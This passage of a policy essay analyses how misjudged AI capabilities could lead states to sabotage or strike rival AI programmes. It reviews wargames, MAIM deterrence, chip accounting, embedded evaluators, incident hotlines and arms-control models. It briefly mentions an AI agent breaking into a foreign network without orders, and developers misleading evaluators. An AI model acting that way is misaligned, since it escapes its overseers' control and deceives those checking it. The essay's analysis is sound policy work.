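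Most games had 8 to 12 players. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and care about AI risk. The rest were for groups that had asked to play, including universities, think tanks, student societies, four AI companies and two insurers. There is no category for government, though three games are listed as "other". At least 39 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Of the 35 in-person games, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

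Few written records of the games exist. The designers asked facilitators to fill in a form after each game, but they did so for only 17 of the 43. They also wrote a report for the client after about a quarter of the games. For the study, a colleague who had run none of the games gave each facilitator his own forms as a reminder. Each then listed the patterns he remembered, and the three sorted their lists together.

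### What players did with partial knowledge

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events "in all games", but they give no count. Victims often found out only near the end, when a rival they had thought was behind turned out to have caught up. Late in the game, one side surprisingly often led in AI research while the other had the stronger hackers. A successful theft in the last turn could then wipe out the lead at once, and even two teams that pooled their defences could lose to an unlucky roll.

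In most games, teams also condemned underhand methods in public while using them in secret. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but when the facilitator privately asked each team whether it was complying, usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity was not. American companies acted without their own government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. A real Chinese official could infer from this that an American government might honestly deny the existence of a project that one of its companies was running.

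In "quite a few games" the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. It learned of the leader's plans from published research or by spying. Most of the examples are cyberattacks, but some teams used troops, and in a few games they used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games China invaded Taiwan, mainly to take its chip factories. The facilitators also noticed that building up ordinary military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power, and they suggest this may be because troops, unlike hackers, gather in public.

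Running the games made the facilitators much more worried about war. They came to think an attack is most likely when a losing side can see that its rival's AI is about to arrive and has no guarantee of staying independent afterwards. If they are right, an accurate estimate can trigger an attack as easily as a wrong one, and a guarantee might do more for peace than better information. But they found such guarantees very hard to design, because the winner could break its promise.

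### What the facilitators' impressions can support

These observations show that informed people who have a reason to fear losing and incomplete information about the rival can persuade themselves to attack, but not how often a real government would. "Quite a few games" might mean six or twenty. The facilitators also designed the game, adjudicated it and compared notes along the way, so their three accounts are not fully independent.

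The rules also encourage some of the behaviour. They include secret actions and hacking strength, and building up military or cyber power is one way to win. The designers deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality. Players lose nothing when a war goes badly. Most players were Western, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones.

The more serious problem for studying miscalculation is that every game has a finish line. The most powerful AI is at the fourth level of the tree, and the team that gets there first clearly gains an enormous advantage. Players may have misjudged how far a rival had got, but they knew the level existed. Real governments do not know whether such a level exists, what it would look like or how many steps away it is.

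A game of this kind could measure miscalculation directly, because the facilitator knows every team's secrets. At the end of each turn, the facilitator could ask each team how far its rivals had got, and afterwards compare the answers with the truth to see whether the teams that attacked had estimated worse than those that held back. *Strategic Insights* reports no such comparison, but future games could easily include one.

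### When a limited strike might look rational

People who want America to race for superintelligence usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a rival should regard the American project as a threat to its existence. They argue that an all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but a limited attack with hackers, conventional missiles or perhaps small nuclear weapons might destroy enough data centres to erase America's lead. America would also want to avoid nuclear war, so it might not retaliate with full force. The rival could reasonably prefer that risk to permanent defeat, and it would have to attack before the AI was finished.

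They allow three exceptions, each of which depends on what the rival believes:

| What the rival believes | What it does, on their assumptions |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is unimportant | Nothing |
| No project exists, because the leader has hidden it | Nothing, though they doubt that anyone could hide a project so large |
| It can win the race itself | Keeps racing |
| The leader is going to win | May risk a limited attack |

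A rival that overestimates its own capabilities stays in the third row and does not attack, at least until it learns its true position. Overconfidence therefore postpones a war here, whereas it causes wars in the bargaining models. A leader that exaggerates its progress, perhaps to please investors, can push its rival from the third row into the fourth.

Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence would be decisive only if it arrived as a very rapid leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But a rapid leap would also leave a rival the least time to detect the project, confirm what it had found and plan an attack. A government is therefore least likely to strike in time when a strike makes the most sense, unless it attacks early, on suspicion.

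### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes using the threat of attack on AI programmes as a deterrent. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and should therefore not try. The sabotage could begin with insiders or hackers quietly spoiling a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power and cooling, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already roughly in this position. They want governments to make it safer by spelling out the steps of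 escalation and building data centres far from cities.

A government that means to carry out the threat has to know a good deal:

- It must know that a bid is under way, which photographs of data centres will not reveal.
- It must know how close the bid is to success. If it acts too early, it provokes a crisis over a project that might have failed by itself, and if it acts too late, it faces the finished system.
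- It must know that sabotage would work. The developer may have copied its weights to another site, or may need only a few weeks to repair the damage.

Suppose a government thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its rival is making a bid, a 60 per cent chance that such a bid would be close enough to justify acting now, and a 50 per cent chance that sabotage would stop a bid that close. Each step is at least as likely as not, but the chance that all three hold and the attack achieves its purpose is 24 per cent.

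Deterrence also works only if the developer believes that its rival can see what it is doing. If an intelligence agency proved this, say by quoting an internal document, it would help the developer find the spy. This problem hardly arises with nuclear weapons, because a country does not need spies to know that it has suffered a nuclear attack.

Other writers soon challenged the proposal. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney wrote *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed changes that MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues cite both pieces and conclude that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to eliminate a rival's programme. The concerns in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* about unreliable intelligence and the lack of a clear threshold also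 apply to MAIM.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on spies to reduce this uncertainty. Espionage is the first step on their escalation ladder, and they also suggest AI-assisted inspections. Reported thefts from AI companies make it plausible that spies could get in. But the three worry most about a system that does AI research without any human contribution, and outsiders find it hardest to estimate how much of a rival's research is done by AI.

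Experts disagree about how visible a superintelligence project would be. Katzke and Futerman think it would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, think that civilian and military AI are almost impossible to distinguish. They could both be right, since a single enormous training run stands out more than an army's use of an ordinary model. At present, though, the largest training runs are commercial.

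### Sabotage needs less certainty than war

Another weakness of MAIM is that the threat works in only one direction. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might trade "its rook for an opponent's queen", a comparison from a commentary on MAIM that he wrote with two RAND colleagues. If each side wrecked the other's best data centre, the follower would lose less. The threat of sabotage might restrain the leader, but the threat of retaliation in kind would hardly restrain the follower. To deter the follower, the leader would have to threaten something worse than damage to the follower's AI industry, and the follower might not believe the threat.

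Mueller also doubts that a country can reassure a rival by making its own AI industry vulnerable. Vulnerability reassures only if the rival believes it could inflict enough pain, and nuclear weapons may be a special case because a few warheads do so much damage. America's AI industry has many sites that can replace one another. It also belongs to private companies, which would have to agree to leave themselves exposed.

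Mueller's remarks about cost suggest that a government might sabotage a rival's training run on a hunch but would want much better evidence before launching missiles. Invading a country is expensive, so the attacker wants to be confident of success. Bribing an engineer or planting faulty code costs very little, so poor odds of success give a government little reason to refrain, especially if it expects nobody to identify it. He adds that attacks small enough to hide will probably do less harm.

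Small attacks can lead to larger ones if the victim also has to guess what happened. Training runs can fail because of faulty chips or bad data, and a developer may not be able to tell such an accident from an attack. If it already suspects its rival, it may blame the rival for a bug. Mueller thinks better ways of tracing attacks would be "unequivocally desirable", and they would also help here because they could clear a country that had done nothing.

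Miles Brundage distinguishes a strike on suspicion from a threat of force against a state that breaks an agreed safety standard. A strike on suspicion happens partly because nobody has said what is forbidden. An agreed standard could make threats less dependent on guesses, because it would define the forbidden act and each state would know in advance how to avoid an attack. MAIM would be more stable with such a standard, though the two governments would first have to negotiate it.

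### Is the danger the fog or the speed?

Kreps and Brundage disagree about what makes an AI race dangerous. For Kreps, the danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when everyone knows that something important is coming but nobody knows how far the others have got. She therefore prefers a quick, visible advance to a slow, hidden one. She notes that the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other from 1945 to 1962, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In the quick race she prefers, rivals would follow each other's progress through signs such as published tests and the scale of computing.

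Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger. Companies already cut corners to keep up. Outside testers now typically get a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier developers sometimes held a model back for many months. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say that the company may relax its safeguards if others do so. Brundage reads the Cold War differently from Kreps. In his view, it became fairly stable only after years of work on strategy, diplomacy and communication, and governments might not get those years with AI because the balance could change within weeks or months. A state that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel compelled to strike first "even with incomplete information". Brundage also fears that automated weapons could react to one another faster than any leader can follow and start a war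 that nobody had decided on.

A simple calculation helps to separate the effects of speed and openness. Suppose that AGI is 100 units of progress away and that each side's intelligence about the other is six months old. If reaching AGI takes ten years, a rival is always 5 units ahead of the latest report. If it takes five years, the rival is 10 units ahead, but the error lasts half as long. The error multiplied by its duration is 50 in both cases. If the intelligence were only three months old, the total would be 25 at either speed.

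In this example, speed alone does not reduce the problem, but openness halves it. The faster race is probably worse, because governments can ignore small errors but may act on large ones. Kreps's argument is stronger when the doubt is about a rival's intentions. Such doubt need not grow as research speeds up, so a shorter wait would mean less exposure to it.

Much also depends on whether states can race quickly and still be open about their progress. Kreps admits that a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that does not, and that Beijing might prefer secrecy. The volume's editors think the dispute will probably depend partly on whether competitive pressure makes openness less likely. The trend so far favours Brundage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that AI research went from very open to much more secretive within several years, while competition grew.

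The two also expect very different timetables:

| Author, writing in 2025 | When advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|
| Kreps | Full AGI in 15 to 30 years |
| Brundage | By the end of 2027, AI that does almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people |
| Mueller | AGI not before the 2030s, and more than a few years after that to spread through economies and armies |

Kreps's main reason for favouring a quick, open race is that it would avoid decades of confusion. That reason disappears if Brundage is right about the date, because the confusion would not last decades anyway. If Kreps is right, Brundage has less reason to fear that diplomacy will run out of time.

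Kreps also hopes that AGI could calm crises by forecasting how a rival would respond to a blockade or sanctions. Fearon is sceptical because there is no real test data for events such as a war between nuclear powers, so leaders would find it very hard to tell whether AGI's forecasts were better than their own or badly misleading. Mueller likewise lists decisions to go to war among the things that would be hardest for AGI to predict.

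### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

A country that could survive coming second in an AI race would have much less reason to attack the leader, and Fearon argues that a nuclear power could survive it. To escape nuclear retaliation, the winner would have to destroy all of its opponent's weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. It would need to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at the same moment, and thousands of machines and people would have to carry out the plan exactly.

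If an attack has 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the chance that they all succeed is 37 per cent. With 3,000 steps, it is 5 per cent. An attacker could improve these odds with spare weapons and overlapping sensors, but without a rehearsal it would never really know what they were.

Fearon is also sceptical of a perfect shield against nuclear attack. Missiles that change course at random and large numbers of decoys could overwhelm it, and a desperate state could smuggle warheads into its enemy's country or launch them from unmanned craft near its ports. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it fairly safe from invasion by much larger powers. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which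 the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which the sides bid with the risks they are prepared to run. An AI-driven economic boom would therefore not guarantee that a state prevailed in a nuclear crisis.

He still expects AI to bring false hopes and false fears. Even a modest improvement in one side's chance of a successful first strike would lead the other to take countermeasures, some of them dangerous, such as missiles that need no further instructions after launch. States could therefore adopt riskier nuclear postures in response to an AI capability that does not work or that nobody has.

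Fearon thinks uncertainty might help in one way. If both sides know that hackers may have got into their military systems, neither can be sure that a complicated operation will go as planned, and both become a little more careful. Rendall and colleagues imagine a state whose forces an enemy has secretly compromised. That state would have no such reason for caution, so the effect depends on whether leaders realise that their systems may be compromised.

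### Belief and disbelief

Mueller accepts much of Fearon's scepticism about wonder weapons, but he worries that a government might attack to stop a rival's "real or imagined progress". Japan attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might be similarly desperate. He therefore advises the leader of the race not to oversell what AGI could do to other countries. But he admits that Washington has little control over this, because companies and individuals with far louder voices have strong incentives to exaggerate to attract investment.

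Rendall and colleagues see some safety in the likelihood that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since it is still a theoretical possibility that they have never encountered. A government that does not believe in superintelligence will not start a war to prevent it, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 on a false estimate, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. Rendall and colleagues still consider this disbelief dangerous because it may lead governments to neglect the risk of losing control of AI.

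This protection may not last, because companies weaken it when they announce that superintelligence is approaching, and so do people who try to warn officials. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that playing Intelligence Rising made the idea of transformative AI seem normal, which is the purpose of the exercise. If Rendall and colleagues are right, teaching officials to take the technology seriously may also remove one of their reasons for not attacking.

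Disbelief could also collapse suddenly, as American complacency about Chinese AI did in a single week in January 2025. A government that changed its mind overnight would lack the contacts, and perhaps the agreement, that years of negotiating over advanced AI would have given it, and it might conclude that it had only months to act. Rendall and colleagues think that states might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

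They also object to the way Fearon argues. He asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of, and he prefers to ask what superintelligence could not do. They reply that a threat may be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that asking whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison shows that the two sides disagree about where the burden of proof lies, which no engineering study would settle. It does not show that Fearon is wrong about submarines or decoys.

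### Facts and judgements

Some of these disagreements would end if people had the right information, while others would continue:

| Question | Fact or judgement? |
|---|---|
| How soon will AGI arrive? | Fact; time will tell |
| Can a government see a rival's bid for dominance in time? | Fact, though the agencies that know most will not say |
| Would sabotage stop a project for long? | Fact; developers know how quickly they recover from failed training runs |
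| Could AI disarm a nuclear power? | Fact, but nobody can test the whole operation |
| Would a particular leader attack on weak evidence? | Judgement about people |
| How sure should a government be before it attacks? | Judgement about values |

Two governments with the same estimate can still choose differently because, as in the bargaining models, the one that fears its rival's success more will attack on weaker evidence. Yet strategists often treat the last two questions like the others.

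Mueller has a wider doubt about how much good information can do, because he thinks major wars usually happen when clever leaders with reasonably good information make poor decisions. He is still fairly hopeful, since wars between states are rare and most attempts at deterrence succeed. He sees no reason why deterrence would work less well over AI unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. More accurate estimates could correct that belief if it were false, but would give leaders a reason to attack if the belief rested on good evidence.

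## Transparency measures: what they reveal, and what early attempts show

Governments could agree to show each other part of what they hide, or require their companies to show it, rather than rely only on spies, benchmarks and satellite photographs to estimate each other's AI capabilities. Whether this would prevent miscalculation depends on what a measure reveals and to whom.

| Measure | What it reveals | Who learns it | Error it could correct |
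|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for chips and data centres | How much compute a side has, and where | A rival government or an international body | Wrong guesses about a rival's resources |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | How strong the internal models are | The developer, and anyone the evaluators may tell | Judging a rival by its released models |
| Required reports | Training runs, test results and risks | Usually the developer's own government | A government's ignorance of its own companies |
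| Incident channels | Whether an event was an accident | The rival government, within hours | Mistaking an accident for an attack |
| Announced release plans | When the next model will appear | Everyone | Surprise at a sudden advance |

### Accounting for chips

Chip makers know how many advanced chips they have sold, and a register could list each one by serial number. Inspectors could pick numbers at random and ask the owners to produce those chips, without needing to know what the chips were computing. If a country had registered a million chips and moved 10,000 of them to a secret site, enough to train Kimi K2.5 in about 20 days, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one chip from the secret site.

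An owner with a few days' warning could fetch the missing chips, so inspectors would have to give very short notice. The register would also miss some chips, such as smuggled ones. Export controls make this worse, because a company that admits to holding a smuggled chip risks punishment. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese firms using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. This gives those firms another reason to hide which chips they use.

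Even a perfect count of a rival's chips would not show how good its algorithms are, so it could not correct a wrong belief about what the rival can do with those chips.

A register of data centres would also show a rival what to attack. Karl Mueller points out in Kreps and colleagues that openness may ease a rival's suspicions while making it better able to attack. A neutral body could publish national totals and keep the locations secret, though spies could then target its records. Publishing the totals could also do harm. If inspectors confirmed the estimate by 80,000 Hours that America has about 16 times China's AI computing power, Chinese leaders might stop believing they could catch up. Katzke and Futerman think a rival that expects to lose might risk an attack.

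### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Evaluators embedded in a laboratory can test internal models, which outsiders cannot access. Their findings could reduce the main uncertainty in comparisons of American and Chinese AI, which is how long each side holds back its best models. ANI reported that in September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

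A developer that wanted to mislead its evaluators could show them one model while training another. That would be harder if the evaluators stayed all year and could see the computing records, because a large training run occupies many people and machines. Poor measurement would remain a problem even if the developer were honest. METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours.

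If evaluators report only to the company, they may make its models safer without correcting anyone's estimate in Beijing. If they publish scores, rivals can see when the race is close, which can make an accident more likely in theoretical models of AI races. Evaluators could instead publish a narrower finding, such as that none of the company's models, including unreleased ones, can yet do AI research without human help. A rival would learn that the development it feared most had not happened, but not who was ahead. However, if the evaluators issued that statement every three months and then stopped, rivals would assume that a model could now do AI research on its own.

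Chinese officials have little reason to trust evaluators who depend on American companies for access, and the two pledges cover no Chinese laboratory. Each evaluator is also one more person who could steal secrets, as Fuchs did at Los Alamos.

### Reports to governments

Several governments make AI developers report to them. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if it uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model for the European market. The Commission can demand further information, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses or gives false answers. California requires large developers to send it summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their own use of internal models. China makes companies register public chatbots with its internet regulator.

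These reports usually stay confidential, so they do little to improve a rival's estimates, but they do correct a government's mistakes about its own side. A government that knows what its companies are doing can at least make true denials, which the American teams in Intelligence Rising often could not do.

A compute threshold is easy to apply, but it misses some strong models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold. A developer could also test its model badly and report the low scores, and a regulator without its own testers might not notice. The AI Act exempts purely military systems and does not cover models that never enter the European market, so it would not apply to a secret state programme.

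The greatest danger of such reports is a leak. A spy who obtained a regulator's files on every leading developer would learn who was ahead, how close the others were and where each had weak security.

### Incident channels

A government can use an incident channel, for example, to tell a rival that an AI agent has broken into a foreign network without orders, or to ask whether the rival caused a training run to fail. The aim is to stop either side from treating an accident as an attack.

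Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents that might start a war. But such channels help only if both sides use them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

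A message also proves little by itself, because a government that had ordered an attack would call it an accident too. The sender could make it more believable with evidence that a guilty government would hide, such as the agent's logs. But the logs would show how skilled the agent was at breaking into networks and how its developer had failed to contain it. The rival might then learn that the sender has an alarming lead or that its laboratory would be easy to sabotage.

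### Release plans

A developer can announce when it will release its next model and roughly how strong it will be. Anyone can check later whether it kept to the plan. It could still mislead by exaggerating to please investors, or by leaving out its best model. Plans also change for honest reasons, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

An announcement can correct people's estimates only if they notice it. OpenAI announced o3 early, but investors still judged DeepSeek's R1 against the older o1.

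A release date can also act as a deadline. Rivals may cut short their testing to release first. A government waiting until the last moment to attack, like the observer in Bas and Coe's model, would learn from the timetable when that moment was.

### Why states seldom let inspectors in

Rivals could trust most of these disclosures more if inspectors confirmed them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom allow inspections. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its output, and rivals could often reach the same political settlement for less money by agreeing to limit arms. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that is not cheating can prove it by allowing inspections.

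Their own explanation is that inspectors see too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, a deal must reveal enough to expose cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state.

In their model, state B can secretly build weapons and state A tries to find out. Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that a deal saves the two sides a total of 1 compared with an arms race or a war. A period of secret building costs B 0.05 and has a 10 per cent chance of success, which would be worth 6 to B. Cheating is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 to B, before allowing for the risk of losing the deal.

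B keeps the deal if its share of the savings, multiplied by the chance that A detects cheating, is at least 0.55. In the model, A learns of a success at once and its monitoring catches unfinished work with probability τ, so A detects cheating with probability 0.1 + 0.9τ. A receives the rest of the savings and keeps the deal only if its share is worth at least as much as it could gain by breaking the deal and using what its inspectors have learned.

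| Chance that monitoring catches unfinished work | Chance that A finds out about cheating | Smallest share that keeps B honest | Most that A can gain from its inspectors' knowledge without breaking the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (spies and satellites only) | 37% | 1.49, more than the deal saves | No deal possible |
| 60% | 64% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 82% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.55 | 0.45 |

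Better monitoring leaves more for A, because a smaller reward is enough to keep B honest. But A also learns more from it. Suppose inspections catch 80 per cent of unfinished work. The deal would hold if they also gave A a military advantage worth 0.2, but if the advantage were worth 0.4, A would break the deal, and B, expecting this, would refuse inspections.

The model makes two assumptions that suit weapons better than AI. It assumes that B cannot hide a success, but a developer can keep a finished AI system secret. It also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm, but an inspector who found a large cluster of chips might mistake an ordinary commercial project for a banned one.

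Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The first is Iraq after the Gulf War. They argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections because he believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. He had some grounds for this belief, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on his security forces. He may also have wanted to keep Iran uncertain about his weapons.

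Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed weaknesses in its forces, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The great powers were most successful at limiting their largest warships, which spies could count without inspectors. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself, for example with satellites. The two accepted inspections only in the rare cases where these would reveal little else.

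There is good evidence that the trade-off obstructed these negotiations, but weaker evidence about its role in rivalries outside the sample. Earlier scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks obstruct agreements mainly by demanding more intrusive monitoring than the other side can safely accept.

### AI in the "dead zone"

In their chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look alike, so an inspector has to examine a system closely to learn its purpose. Because AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, a close examination also reveals much else. An inspector can visit a nuclear power station and learn almost nothing about the country's tanks, but inspecting an AI model might require seeing its algorithms, its training data and the plans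 for using it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think that an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would not work.

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed ICBMs and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s the military had put its missiles in underground silos to protect them, while the civilian space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, and observers could easily tell the two apart. They want leading states and companies to create a similar difference on purpose, through what they call an AI cartel. Members would fit military AI with a cryptographic mark, run it on separate hardware or isolated networks, and audit one another. They would deny military AI technology to outsiders who rejected the rules.

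Companies might join because staying out would cost them more. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of the American chemical industry, which faced losses of up to $600 million a year if the United States stayed outside the treaty banning chemical weapons. Governments also buy a lot of AI and could make membership a condition of their contracts.

Under the cartel, a rival would learn what a system was for but not who was ahead. Knowing a system's purpose might prevent some false alarms. But a government that wanted to hide a weapon would leave the mark off, so auditors would still have to look inside unmarked systems, where the dead zone begins. Countries outside the cartel might also see it as a plan to keep them weak.

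Vaynman and Volpe concede that cartel members would cheat if a secret advantage could be large or last long. They assume that the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals, and that commercial breakthroughs will stay fairly visible. People who expect an intelligence explosion reject the first assumption. The second looks weaker since companies began withholding models as strong as Anthropic's Mythos. The cartel might therefore prevent a race in ordinary military AI but fail to prevent the kind of race most likely to lead to an attack.

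### A narrower agreement

Katzke and Futerman had already answered earlier versions of this argument in 2024. They agree that no treaty could control AI in general, but think one limited to superintelligence could work. They argue that a superintelligence project would look different from most civilian AI and would not be part of the economy until it succeeded. It would need enormous data centres, which satellites can already see, so an agreement to forbid such projects would expose little that rivals did not know. A government could protect its other secrets by keeping the computers that train frontier models away from those that run its military AI.

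They also argue that the monitoring need not be very good, because each side would prefer that nobody raced. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A side that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is above 1/9.

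The result depends on the assumption that racing alone is worth only 2. More generally, if racing alone is worth w, a government should hold back only if p is above 1/(11 − w):

| Value of racing alone | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 91% |
| More than 10 | No level is enough |

Katzke and Futerman choose a low value because they think the winner of a race would probably face a war, lose control of its AI or see its own democracy collapse. A leader who does not share those fears is nearer the bottom of the table and would demand almost perfect monitoring. Agreement about the dangers could therefore help a treaty as much as better inspections would.

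They admit the plan would become harder to monitor if developers learned to split a training run among many sites, or if better algorithms reduced the compute required. Growth in commercial AI also makes monitoring harder, because satellite images don't show whether a company's training run is ordinary or forbidden.

### Revealing intentions

Disclosures about capability leave a rival's intentions in doubt. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They argue that this approach is worth comparing with other ways to prevent a war, but do not claim that it is the best.

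One difficulty is that promises America makes today have to hold even if it becomes far stronger. Fear of losing a good reputation normally discourages a government from breaking its word, but it may matter little to a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Another difficulty is that leaders change, and so do their aims once they have more power, so an adversary may believe the current president and still fear the next one.

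Spending money on reassurance would not show that a government is restrained, because an aggressive government would spend it too. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a restrained America. It is worth 30 to an aggressive America, which also hopes to gain 20 by dominating its rivals later. The restrained America would spend up to 10 on reassurance, and the aggressive one would be willing to spend as much. A better signal is a deposit that the government loses only if it attacks. In this example, a deposit worth more than 20 would make even an aggressive America keep its word.

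Patell and Guest suggest that AI chips could serve as the deposit. America could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if America broke its promise. But a country with a decisive advantage might take the chips back by force, or be so rich by then that it would not miss them. Patell and Guest think this and their other strong measures are very unlikely to win political support at present.

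America could also try to prove that its AI systems could not help it dominate others, or would refuse to. Adversaries would have to inspect the known systems and check that there were no secret ones, perhaps by tracking large amounts of compute across the United States. To make a convincing promise about its intentions, America would therefore have to make the same disclosures about capability that make governments nervous.

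Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the adversary is uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that America would get it, and a 50 per cent chance that America would then use it against them. They would put the overall threat at 12.5 per cent. If they would attack at 10 per cent, a modest signal that lowered the third probability to 30 per cent would reduce the threat to 7.5 per cent and avert the attack. If they were certain of the first two points, the same signal would leave the threat at 30 per cent, still above the threshold.

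Some signals could backfire by suggesting that an alarming lead is near. If the Pentagon promised to use AI-designed weapons only in response to aggression, for example, a foreign government could conclude that such weapons were on the way. Patell and Guest think the benefit probably outweighs this risk, because the promise would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. Washington also does not control every signal. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

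### Trading knowledge for restraint

In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether the leader in a technology race could persuade the laggard to stay out by sharing some of its discoveries. The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them and received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build a nuclear weapon but only nine have, partly because of the treaty and partly for other reasons, such as US protection of its allies.

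In the model, research by either side sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both. One discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, which brings a large reward to the side that reaches it first and a large loss to the other. Under a deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older piece of knowledge each time it makes a discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing.

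Sharing knowledge with the laggard works better than paying it to stop racing. If the leader paid the laggard each year, the laggard would fall so far behind that its threat to resume racing would no longer be credible, and the leader could stop paying. The laggard would expect this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to the leader for its threat to remain credible.

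The size of the gap determines whether both sides want the deal. In one of their examples, where the stakes are high, only a gap of two discoveries works:

| Leader's advantage | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers to race | Prefers a deal | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Prefers a deal | Prefers a deal | Deal |
| 3 discoveries or more | Prefers a deal | Prefers to race | Race |

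The leader's behaviour in the last row follows from the example's numbers, which use the cost of one round of research as the unit. The leader gains about 8.6 in present value by keeping one discovery to itself permanently, and loses only about 2.7 from the accidents that a racing laggard would cause. A leader that feels sure of winning therefore has little reason to share, whereas one that might lose the race has much more at stake. When the benefits of ordinary AI advances are smaller, a wide gap no longer prevents a deal, and may even persuade the laggard to drop out without one.

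A mistaken estimate could therefore prevent an otherwise possible agreement. The leader would refuse to share if it thought the gap was three discoveries when it was really two. Better information would make that agreement possible, but it would end one that the leader had accepted only because it underestimated the gap. Stafford and Trager find that bargains can survive when each side monitors the other's compliance imperfectly. In their main model, though, both sides know the size of the gap, whereas analysts of American and Chinese AI do not. The model also measures knowledge in equal units, and they leave open how governments would do this.

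Sharing older discoveries could itself be dangerous if they helped the laggard build weapons or catch up faster than expected. American policy currently favors restriction over sharing. The government treats the transfer of skills through distillation as theft and keeps tightening its controls on chips.

### Washington and Shenzhen

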